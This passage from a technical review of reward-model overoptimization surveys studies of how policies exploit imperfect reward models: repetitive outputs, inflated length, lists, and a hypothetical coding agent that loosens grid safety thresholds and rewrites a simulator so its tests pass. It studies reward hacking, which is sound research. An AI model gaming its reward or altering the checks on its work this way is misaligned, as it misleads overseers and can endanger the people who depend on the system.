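- *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some do no harm to training and some even help. Its measures that weight errors by the harm they do usually predict the trained policy's performance better, but often still weakly.
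- *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots, describes a failure that a falling gold curve would miss altogether, in which overall task success rises while one specific kind of mistake becomes more common.

This evidence weakens the third premise, because developers usually check for shrinking errors on held-out comparisons, which provide too little information about the outputs that optimization will select. It doesn't refute the second premise, that errors shrink with scale.

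The finding that policy size hardly matters also looks less secure. It rests on only two sizes, as *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out. Raychev and colleagues trained policies of several sizes with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 training steps and the 4-billion-parameter one after about 320, while smaller policies were still near their best when the measurements ended at around 460. This suggests that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. It doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at equal KL distance rather than after equal numbers of steps. By contrast, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested models from 2 to 32 billion parameters and found that the larger ones exploited their reward less, though the largest still did so in 11.9% of cases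 with the better of two reward designs.

Raychev and colleagues are rightly cautious about their gold judge. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy at its peak gold rating began with the same opening line. People who vote for stories on Reddit would probably tire of that quickly, but the gold judge compares only two stories at a time, so its ratings don't account for the repetition. When a different, larger judge compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred those from the direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

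### Disagreement between reward models

In practice, there is no gold model to check scores against. Researchers can instead train several reward models and see where they disagree. If a policy scores highly because of accidents in one model's training, the other models should not score it as highly.

Bai and colleagues ran Anthropic's split-data experiment, described earlier, with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They scored each policy with reward models of all seven sizes trained on the other half of the comparisons. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. When each policy trained against a reward model of its own size, the small policies eventually scored poorly on the largest reward model trained on the other half. These results, based on human labels, agree with what Gao and colleagues found using a gold model.

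In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried to use disagreement between reward models during optimization. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random numbers that set the scoring layer's starting values and the order of the data. Besides averaging the five scores, they tried two more cautious ways of combining them. One takes the lowest score. The other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, so that an output loses points when the models disagree about it.

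They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. In some runs, however, they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, because human labelers disagree at least that often. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, the two cautious methods showed no overoptimization, with or without the noise. The final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Plain averaging still overoptimized on noisy labels.

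Overoptimization was harder to eliminate in reinforcement learning. The cautious methods reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which reduced performance considerably. Ensembles added to the gains from larger reward models and more data, so they remove some error that remains after scaling, at least at these sizes.

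Random flips are mild noise, because three-quarters of the labels still favor the better output. Coste and colleagues therefore kept the fourth premise, as Gao and colleagues had.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They used human labels for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and acting as a helpful assistant. In a third task, they rewarded summaries for staying faithful to their source. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text each one saw. They made five reward models per task from each language model.

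The 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but they diverged under optimization. For both tasks with human comparisons, two reward models built on different language models scored a different output highest among the same 16 more than half of the time. Reward models built on the same language model agreed more and tended to overrate the same outputs. Even at the larger sizes, there was still a gap between the score a reward model gave its top output and the score that output got from reward models built on a different language model.

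Combining reward models built on five different language models helped more than combining five built on the same one. When the largest reward models selected the best of 64 summaries in the Reddit task, an automatic evaluator preferred the selected summary to one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble built on one language model and 90% for an ensemble built on five. Under reinforcement learning, overoptimization was least common with the most diverse ensembles, but it still occurred.

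The first evaluator, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, missed some of the remaining error because it couldn't detect faults that it had also learned from those data. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model that had not seen the data, they found more cases in which further optimization made the outputs worse.

An example shows why. An ensemble of five reward models scores two outputs that are both worth exactly 0. One model has a quirk that makes it give the first output a score of 2, while the other four score it correctly. All five overrate the second output by roughly 1. The last column uses half the variance as the penalty, the setting that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n.

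| Scores from the five models | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.99 |

Both cautious methods remove most or all of the first error and little of the second, so a policy optimized against the ensemble will shift toward outputs with the second error. Adding models to the ensemble doesn't prevent this. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that as an ensemble grows, a policy optimized against its average score approaches one optimized against the average of infinitely many such models. The remaining difference shrinks with the square root of the number of models. If that infinite average equals the true reward, the policy becomes as good as one trained on the true reward, but if all the models share an error, the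 policy converges just as reliably on that error.

The errors that ensemble members share depend on how researchers train them. Coste and colleagues trained all five of their models on the same comparisons, so a misleading chance pattern in that sample would affect all five. Bai and colleagues split the data, which can expose such a pattern but not an error that comes from a shared pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues used different pretrained models, which can expose some of those errors. No such method exposes an error in the labels themselves, because every member learns from them.

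Eisenstein and colleagues found five patterns that emerged in their policies' outputs during training and that every reward model in the ensemble rewarded. After training against the ensemble, the helpful assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much more from the original. Policies rewarded for factual accuracy made their summaries shorter and left out numbers, which avoided the risk of stating wrong ones.

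These habits have different origins. Lists were equally common in the answers labelers preferred and those they rejected, so the labels gave the reward models no obvious reason to favor lists. The models probably all extrapolated wrongly in the same way, and labels on answers full of lists might correct them. Labelers did slightly prefer longer summaries and more copying, and optimization exaggerated both. More comparisons of the same kind would confirm that preference, though comparisons that included very long summaries might show where it ends. The ensemble's members agreed in both cases, so their agreement didn't indicate which remedy was needed.

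## How much optimization a given amount of data supports

More comparisons raised the peak of true quality in these experiments. The third premise of the overfitting view concerns the rate: a reward model's errors must shrink as fast as optimization finds them. Aouad and colleagues derive a rate for a simple model, in which the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

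where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance in nats. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization has nothing left to gain from the data.

### Why the gain has two limits

The model starts with a large stock of possible responses. The true reward of each one is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a candidate answer with probability p, so p describes how much different prompts overlap in the answers they allow. Labelers compare M pairs of responses, which the developer picks before knowing the prompt or anything about the rewards. A policy then sees the labels and the candidates and chooses one response. The starting policy ignores reward, so it earns μ on average, and the gain is whatever the new policy earns above that. Aouad and colleagues prove that

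gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The limit from the KL distance follows from a standard inequality in information theory. For any quantity f that depends on the chosen response,

average of f under the new policy ≤ K + log(average of e^f under the starting policy).

Let f be t × (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. Under the starting policy, rewards follow the bell curve, so the average of e^f is e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives gain ≤ σ√(2K).

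M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Since rewards are independent, the labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing an unlabeled one gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't beat an imaginary chooser who knows the exact reward of every labeled candidate and takes the best one, or takes an unlabeled response if every labeled candidate is below average.

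Call this chooser's gain Z. For any t > 0, e^(tZ) can't exceed the sum of 1 (for the unlabeled option) and e^(t × (reward − μ)) for each labeled candidate. There are on average at most 2pM labeled candidates, so this sum averages at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2). The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so t × (average of Z) ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and choosing the t that gives the smallest bound shows that Z averages at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

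This limit comes from the responses that nobody labeled, so it would remain even if every label were perfectly accurate.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the limit. They pick about √(2M) responses and have labelers compare every pair, which takes at most M comparisons and produces a complete ranking. The policy draws about e^K of the ranked candidates at random and keeps the best. For large M and K, its gain is within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit. If the labels are noisy, the policy can rank responses by the share of comparisons they win, and the resulting loss disappears as M grows.

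### The price of another nat

The table applies the limit from the data to the range of M in the experiment. Gains are in standard deviations of the true reward. "Full overlap" means that every response is a candidate for every prompt.

| Comparisons | KL distance supported, full overlap | Largest gain, full overlap | Largest gain, overlap of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 nats | 3.8 | 1.3 |
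| 6,000 | 9.4 nats | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 60,000 | 11.7 nats | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| 300,000 | 13.3 nats | 5.2 | 3.6 |

With full overlap, 500 times as much data raises the limit from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, or by 37%. Doubling the data supports only 0.69 nats more. Doubling the KL distance requires roughly squaring the amount of data, so a developer with 300,000 comparisons would need about 180 billion to go from 13.3 to 26.6 nats. Supporting the 250 nats at which the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues became garbled would take around 10^108 comparisons. A reward model can be reliable at that distance only if it generalizes from outputs that people have labeled to outputs that they haven't.

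Aouad and colleagues tested the formula in the experiment described earlier, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of three sizes. A 4-billion-parameter policy generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public site where people compare chatbots. The gold model labeled 300 pairs of responses per prompt, so the smallest data set, with 600 comparisons, covers two prompts, and the largest, with 300,000, covers all 1,000. They then optimized against each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each, using best-of-n and a reweighting of the same responses that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They recorded the highest gold reward reached.

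The curve a + b√(log M), where M is the amount of data, explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the peaks across ten data sizes. This held for each of ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimization method. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, the curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. The peaks therefore grow much more slowly than a power of M such as √M.

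A curve in log M, without the square root, fits almost as well. It explained 99.0% in the same setting, and it did slightly better than the square-root version for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. With noiseless labels, statistical tests favored the square root for the two larger proxies but couldn't distinguish the formulas for the smallest. Over this range, curves of the two shapes with the same endpoints never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. Even far outside the range, they lead to similar advice. A further millionfold increase in data would add 1.6 times the rise already seen with the square root and 2.2 times without it.

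The experiment supports the formula better than it supports the explanation behind it. The model assumes that rewards are independent, so a policy gains nothing from unlabeled responses. But in the experiment, the gold model had labeled none of the test responses for the proxies, so the whole gain came from generalization. The parameter p represents generalization between prompts, but only as a single adjustable number. The curves may also have flattened simply because each prompt had only 8,192 responses. The best of that many draws from a bell curve is on average 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, and even a perfect proxy couldn't exceed that.

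The assumption of independence probably makes the theorem too pessimistic about real reward models. If the quality of an answer depended on ten features that a network could recognize, a few thousand labels might determine the weight of each, and the amount of data would no longer limit optimization. The assumption of a bell curve seems to matter less. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold rewards for four prompts and found all four skewed towards low scores, but still obtained the predicted growth.

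The theorem also assumes that labels depend only on the true reward and possibly random noise. If labelers favor confident phrasing, the formula instead limits how far a developer can optimize for labelers' approval. Finally, it assumes that the comparisons are fixed in advance, so the developer cannot ask labelers about outputs the optimizer finds. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

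This supports the third premise, because more data lets a developer optimize further before the gains stop. But the data required grows exponentially, since each additional nat of optimization multiplies it by a fixed factor.

### A proxy that selection doesn't mislead

True reward doesn't have to fall once a policy reaches the limit on the gain. A side result in the same proof describes a proxy for which true reward never falls, even with very few labels.

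The proxy is the posterior mean, the expected true reward of a response given all the labels. Bayes' rule computes it from two ingredients: a prior, which describes how true rewards vary before anyone labels anything, and a probability model of how labels depend on rewards. Aouad and colleagues show that if the proxy is the exact posterior mean, then for every policy that chooses on the basis of the labels and the prompt,

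average true reward = average proxy score.

The policy chose its response based on the labels, so its choice adds no information about that response beyond what the labels contain, and the posterior mean already takes the labels into account. A policy that optimizes harder against the posterior mean gets a higher average proxy score, and therefore a higher average true reward.

Suppose true rewards follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. One output has a raw score of 3, with an error variance of 0.25. Another, of a kind that labelers rarely saw, has a raw score of 4, with an error variance of 3. The posterior mean divides each score by 1 plus its error variance, which gives 2.4 for the first output and 1.0 for the second. An optimizer picks the second output if it uses raw scores, but the first if it uses posterior means. An output unlike anything in the labels gets a posterior mean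 close to the average, so optimizing posterior means does not favor it.

Decision analysts call the problem that this solves the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows that, in a simple case, someone who picks the option with the highest estimate among three will be disappointed on average by 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates. With thirty options, the average disappointment is about two standard deviations. The remedy is again to compute posterior means, which requires a prior over the true values and a description of how accurate the estimates are.

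If the prior is wrong, the guarantee fails. For example, suppose true rewards and errors both have variance 1, but a developer believes that rewards have variance 4 and takes the best of 1,000 outputs. The winner's raw score averages 4.58. The developer multiplies it by 4/5 and expects a true reward of 3.67, but the correct factor is 1/2, and the true reward averages 2.29. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that people's priors are generally wider than the true distribution because they express ignorance, so the correction usually removes only part of the bias.

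A wrong model of the labels has a similar effect, and more labels don't fix it. In the worked example with a fixed bias of variance 0.25, unlimited labels gave the winner a score of 3.62 and a true value of 2.90. A developer who believes that labelers make only random mistakes will take 3.62 as the true value, since random mistakes would have averaged out. A developer who knows the size of the bias, but not which outputs it favors, will multiply every score by 0.8 and correctly expect 2.90. The same output still wins, so the true gain remains 0.34 lower than with unbiased labels. Recovering the 0.34 requires knowing which outputs labelers overrate, and their labels don't contain that information.

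Real reward models' scores differ from posterior means because standard training finds a single set of scores that fits the labels, and nothing in it reliably pulls scores towards the average where labels are scarce. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) explains that the data don't directly constrain the model outside the region they cover, so an optimizer amplifies the model's errors there instead of averaging over them. Penalizing outputs on which an ensemble disagrees, as Coste and colleagues did, is a rough substitute for this missing pull towards the average.

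So a shortage of data limits how much true quality can improve, but true quality falls only if the reward model is overconfident about inputs its training data doesn't cover. This fits the overfitting view as long as the labels are sound, and it suggests that handling uncertainty better could prevent some overoptimization without new labels.

### Small average errors

Developers can't measure a reward model's error on every output, so they rely on averages. A simple calculation shows how much an average guarantees. Suppose a policy has finitely many possible outputs, and labelers judge outputs drawn at random from a distribution in which the least likely output has probability q > 0. Let ε be the reward model's average absolute error over that distribution.

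An optimizer picks the output with the highest score. It loses true value only if the reward model overrates this output or underrates the truly best one. The loss, called regret, is at most the sum of these two errors. Each of the two outputs has probability at least q, so a sum above ε/q would push the average error above ε. Regret is therefore at most ε/q.

The regret approaches zero as the average error does, so the overfitting view is correct in that limit, provided that the labels reflect what people want. But for any fixed average error, however small, some distributions allow a very large regret. With ε = 0.001, the reward model could overrate an output of probability one in a million by 1,000 points. The guarantee is useless for language models because q is so small. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are more than 10^447 possible texts of 100 tokens,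 so at least one has a probability below 10^−447.

Limiting the KL distance helps, but the possible error still grows at a similar exponential rate as the limit is raised. A policy K nats from its starting point could draw all its outputs from a set that originally had probability e^(−K). If the reward model's errors are all in that set, the average error is e^K times what it was at the start, or about 1,100 times at 7 nats and 1.2 million times at 14. Random errors shrink only with the square root of the number of labels. A typical reward model will do better than this worst case, but a developer can't tell how much better from the initial average error alone.

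In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measured how often optimizing a proxy eventually lowers the true reward in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and made proxies by blending the two in different proportions. Optimizing the proxy raised the true reward and then lowered it in 19.3% of the experiments.

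They explain this geometrically, describing each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible points fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. As long as the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, a step in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The smaller the angle between the two reward functions, the less likely this is.

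The angle also determines how much optimization is safe. If a developer knows the angle is at most θ, and the proxy's gain per unit of movement declines along the path, true reward can't fall while that gain stays above sin θ times the proxy's steepest possible rate. The threshold is 50% of the steepest rate for a proxy within 30 degrees of the true reward and 17% for one within 10 degrees, so a more accurate proxy permits more optimization. Stopping at this threshold prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but it also stopped many runs that were still improving and lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgments of the true reward. Only the second method would detect a consistent bias in the labels.

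### Rare, very large errors

The distribution of an error can matter more than its average size. A distribution has light tails if the chance of exceeding a value t falls at least exponentially as t grows, and heavy tails if that chance falls more slowly than any exponential. The bell curve has light tails, while a power law, where the chance falls like 1/t³ for example, has heavy tails.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy score as true value plus error and prove that the effect of optimization depends on how heavy the error's tails are. If true value and error are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises true value without limit, as in the earlier bell-curve example. If the error is heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy score at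 an arbitrarily small KL distance, with almost no gain in true value.

The proof of the heavy-tailed result constructs such a policy. Suppose the starting policy's scores exceed t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. A new policy raises the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred and otherwise behaves as before. Scores above 1,000 average 1,500, so the average score rises by about 15 points, while the KL distance from the starting policy is only 0.15 nats. If the new policy instead scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the average again rises by 15 points, but the KL distance is just 0.0003 nats. If scores followed a bell curve, a KL distance of 0.15 nats could raise the average by at most 0.55 standard deviations. In the heavy-tailed case, the KL penalty does little to keep the policy away from the outputs with the most extreme errors.

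In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out a case where true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the measurement error follows a power law. The error's standard deviation is only 1/256 of true quality's, so measured scores and true quality have a correlation of 0.99999. Selecting for higher measured scores at first raises average quality. With stricter selection, average quality falls sharply and eventually returns to 0.5, the same as for options chosen at random. Because quality never exceeds 1, a measured score of 5 must be mostly error and gives almost no information about quality.

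El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for such cases: the fraction of options selected should be no smaller than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. The rule allows keeping the top 49% if the correlation is 0.9 and the top 14% if it is 0.99. Keeping the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. As KL distances, these selections are 0.7, 1.9 and 4.6 nats. Halving the error allows another 0.69 nats, which takes four times the data if the error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Under that assumption, the allowed KL distance grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. The model of Aouad and colleagues also gives a logarithm, though its assumptions are quite different.

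Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of heavy-tailed errors in two open reward models, now dated, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked much like a bell curve, but its scores for random strings of tokens didn't clearly show whether the tails were heavy. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would move 13 nats from the starting policy and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points, so it would be a poor exploit. Light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and a stronger search might find more effective exploits.

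Developers can also prevent the heavy-tailed failure by changing the method instead of the data. Bounding the reward avoids it, but can distort a goal such as profit, where rare huge gains and losses matter. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that replacing the KL distance with a related measure, the Rényi divergence, keeps the proxy score from growing without limit for a broad class of heavy tails.

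### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models have light-tailed errors, the theorem for independent errors implies that true value should keep rising, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true value are not independent, because the features a policy exploits to get a high score also make its outputs worse. This is the main objection to applying the tail theorems to real systems, and it applies to the theorem for heavy-tailed errors as well as the one for light-tailed errors.

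Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is not independent of true value and the reassurance no longer holds. True value follows a bell curve with variance 1. The error follows a bell curve with variance 4 when true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error has light tails and averages zero at every true value.

If we keep only outputs that score above 10, nearly all of them will be ordinary outputs with large errors. A true value above 10 has a probability of about 10^−23, and an ordinary output with an error of 9 or more is over 10^16 times as likely. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outputs approaches 1 and can go no higher. (Kwa and colleagues state the limit as 0, but it is above 0 here because, among ordinary outputs, those with higher true values need smaller errors to pass.) If every output had the same error variance of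 4, the average true value of the selected outputs would be about a fifth of the threshold and would grow with it without limit.

Removing the error from exceptional outputs thus made strong selection less effective. Labels could do the same if they make a reward model more accurate on the best and worst outputs but leave it noisy on mediocre ones. Reducing the total error therefore does not guarantee a better result, even when the errors are unbiased.

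Optimization can make the goal worse when the error is heavy-tailed and depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that when goal and error together follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, the goal still rises without limit, whatever the correlation between them. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to occur where the goal is small, and optimization drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the power law is steeper, which makes extreme errors rarer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, yet optimization makes the goal infinitely bad. The worst outputs have the heaviest-tailed errors, so the highest scores increasingly come from them. The average and variance of the error are the easiest quantities to estimate from more data, but they do not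 reveal this problem.

Unfamiliar outputs can also be worse than the starting point. Aouad and colleagues exclude this possibility by giving every unlabeled response an average reward of μ. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that fully optimizes a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes, not how the agent reaches them. They assume that doing nothing in particular is fairly safe, but that competently pursuing an unrelated goal usually ends terribly. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs the software of an energy grid and is scored on outages and test results. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also rewrites the simulator so that its code passes the tests. Both changes raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

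Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on the information about people's preferences that a safe proxy must contain:

information ≥ (1 / attainability) × (information factor).

Attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried. The proxy needs at least as many bits as the information factor divided by the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The information factor grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If it is 2.3 bits and no outcome has an attainability above one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so developers would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons. Low attainability raises the requirement this much because the proxy must identify enough safe outcomes that at least one will be within reach.

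This limit, too, depends on how well labels generalize. The basic theorem assumes that different outcomes have independent rewards. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, and argue that the requirement stays enormous if the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But if a capable agent can almost always reach some broad group, such as all futures in which the grid keeps running safely, that group's attainability is close to 1 and the requirement drops to a few bits. The theorem then no longer rules out a safe proxy built from a modest amount of data.

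Even when the requirement is out of reach, a proxy with little information can be useful if the optimization is weak enough. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, which states that, under a mild condition, for any positive number of bits there is a proxy and a level of optimization that does better than the uninformed starting policy. Optimizing beyond what the data support can leave a developer in their model far worse off than before, whereas a developer in the model of Aouad and colleagues ends up with unlabeled responses and loses only the gain.

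## What more human labels buy

Developers usually judge whether extra labels were worth buying by the reward model's accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the labeler's choice higher. Random guessing gets 50%. Researchers have measured accuracy with training sets ranging from a few thousand comparisons to tens of millions, and the results depend heavily on where the training labels came from and who labeled the test set.

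### Points per doubling

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size by about 1.8. Trained on all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model came close to the accuracy of a single human labeler.

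If every doubling of the data adds the same 1.1 points, each point costs more than the last. Ten doublings would add 11 points but multiply the data by 1,024, from about 65,000 comparisons to 66 million. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates the labor cost of human preference data at $1.30 to $1.55 per comparison. At that price, the original data set would cost $84,000 to $100,000, and the enlarged one $86 million to $103 million. The tenth doubling would account for half of the larger cost.

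Collecting a thousand times as many comparisons as Stiennon and colleagues did would also take millions of labeler hours, since theirs took thousands. Harder material takes even longer. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) recorded 419 seconds for a simple choice between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. At seven minutes each, 66 million comparisons would take nearly 3,900 people a year of full-time work.

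Ten doublings of model size would take the 6.7-billion-parameter model to 6.9 trillion parameters and add 18 points. The 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with labelers 70.8% of the time in one test, so adding both gains would bring agreement to almost 100%. That is impossible because labelers don't agree with one another nearly that often.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

In the same test, two labelers who judged the same pair of summaries agreed 68.6% of the time. This limits how accurate any reward model can be. Suppose that for every pair, a share q of labelers prefers the more popular summary. A perfect predictor always picks the more popular one and matches a random labeler with probability q. Two random labelers agree with probability

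q² + (1 − q)².

Setting this to 0.686 gives a q of about 0.80, so the perfect predictor would be about 80% accurate. The ceiling is lower if labelers disagree more on some pairs than on others. If they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling would be 68.6%. The true figure lies in between. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority view of a few other labelers matched a labeler's choice 74.4% of the time, so a reward model could do at least about that well.

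At 70.8%, the model therefore had between 4 and 10 points left to gain. If each doubling of the data adds 1.1 points, the model would reach the ceiling after four to nine doublings. This estimate is rough because the 1.1 points and the 70.8% may come from different sets of comparisons.

The ceiling applies to measured accuracy, and a reward model can keep improving after reaching it. When Stiennon and colleagues used their own choices as the standard, the reward model agreed with them 78.0% of the time, about as often as a single labeler (77.7%) but less often than a group of labelers (84.4%). If labelers' mistakes are random, more labels should move the model towards the group's standard. The researchers also found that discarding low-confidence labels generally made the reward model worse and that leaving out the less reliable workers didn't help, so even noisy labels carried some information.

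Agreement between labelers varies with the task and the people. The researchers who ran the summary project agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of pairs they had discussed. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from details that one person noticed and another missed, though discussion also puts pressure on people to conform. In *TaP* (2025), people labeling chatbot answers agreed almost 80% of the time.

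People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to judge the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had originally called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Even a reward model fitted to a single person would have a maximum accuracy well below 100%.

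Language models label more consistently than people and far more cheaply. In *TaP*, they agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, and *Human or Synthetic?* puts the cost of generating and labeling a pair by machine at one to two cents. But language models can agree on a label that is wrong, just as reward models in an ensemble can agree on a wrong score.

### Fifteen million forum votes

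Votes on public forums are another cheap source of human judgments. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) used them to train reward models on far more data than anyone had commissioned from labelers. The team collected about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and treated the answer with more net votes as the better one. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once, and measured the loss (the average penalty per comparison) on 12 test sets from other sources.

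The results depended on the kind of test:

- **Planted flaws.** Three test sets contain answers with inserted factual errors, or polished answers that are incomplete or off the topic. The loss fell as a power law at every model size, so each doubling of the data removed about the same percentage of it.
- **Objective questions.** Six sets cover coding, mathematics, factual knowledge and following instructions, where one answer is verifiably right. The 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily on all six. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones, and the smallest didn't learn to generalize to any.
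- **Subjective preferences.** Three sets record which answer chatbot users, trained annotators or the language model GPT-4 preferred. The loss soon stopped falling, or even rose, whatever the size of the model.

Wang and colleagues infer from the tests with planted flaws that the weaknesses policies exploit in reward models may come from too little training data. This is the overfitting view, and their experiment supports its second premise with real human judgments. The objective tests also show that the benefit of more data depends on model size, since a small model can't learn from votes what makes a difficult answer correct.

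The evidence doesn't fully support this inference, though. Researchers wrote the planted flaws, and a reward model that detects them may still miss the flaws an optimizer finds. Stack Exchange voters also tend to mark down wrong or irrelevant answers, so the labels in these tests favored better answers. The experiment can't show what more data would do when voters reward a flaw.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the trend is missing on subjective tests because of a conflict over style. Training on more votes weakened the models' preference for long, heavily formatted answers, but some of the people and programs that labeled the tests favored such answers. To check this explanation, the team measured each answer's length and its numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. They then fitted a formula that predicts the test labels from these features and the reward model's scores, so that a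 model was no longer penalized for ignoring style.

With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on chatbot users' votes, though not on GPT-4's preferences. Style therefore explains part of why larger models had seemed no better, but not why more data failed to help, which Wang and colleagues call an open question. The correction changed almost nothing for the trained annotators' preferences, which showed no upward trend either.

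The team's analysis of training shows that more data can remove the part of a style bias that comes from a learned shortcut. Early on, the models identified the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was longer but only 57% when it was shorter, because they had learned that "longer is better". Accuracy on shorter preferred answers then rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, while accuracy on longer ones held steady.

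The voters also favored longer answers, but less strongly than the models did. More data and larger models narrowed this gap, but more votes would not make the models favor length less than the voters did.

Training on forum votes also helped models later trained on ordinary comparisons. With 7,000 comparisons, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at spotting polished but wrong answers from 78.9% to 86.6%. With 800,000, the gain was smaller, from 83.4% to 85.7%. Forum votes can therefore make up for a shortage of labels, but they add less once labels are plentiful.

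The same experiments suggest that preferences are harder to predict now than they were for Reddit summaries. Without the forum votes, going from 7,000 to 800,000 comparisons raised accuracy on chatbot users' votes from 63.3% to 66.2%, or about 0.4 points per doubling. This rate is rough because the two training sets differ in more than size, but it is well below the 1.1 points per doubling found for the summaries in 2020.

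### Forty million pooled pairs

Developers can also pool the comparisons that others have published. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Skywork AI, the company behind the project, trained reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on those 26 million pairs.

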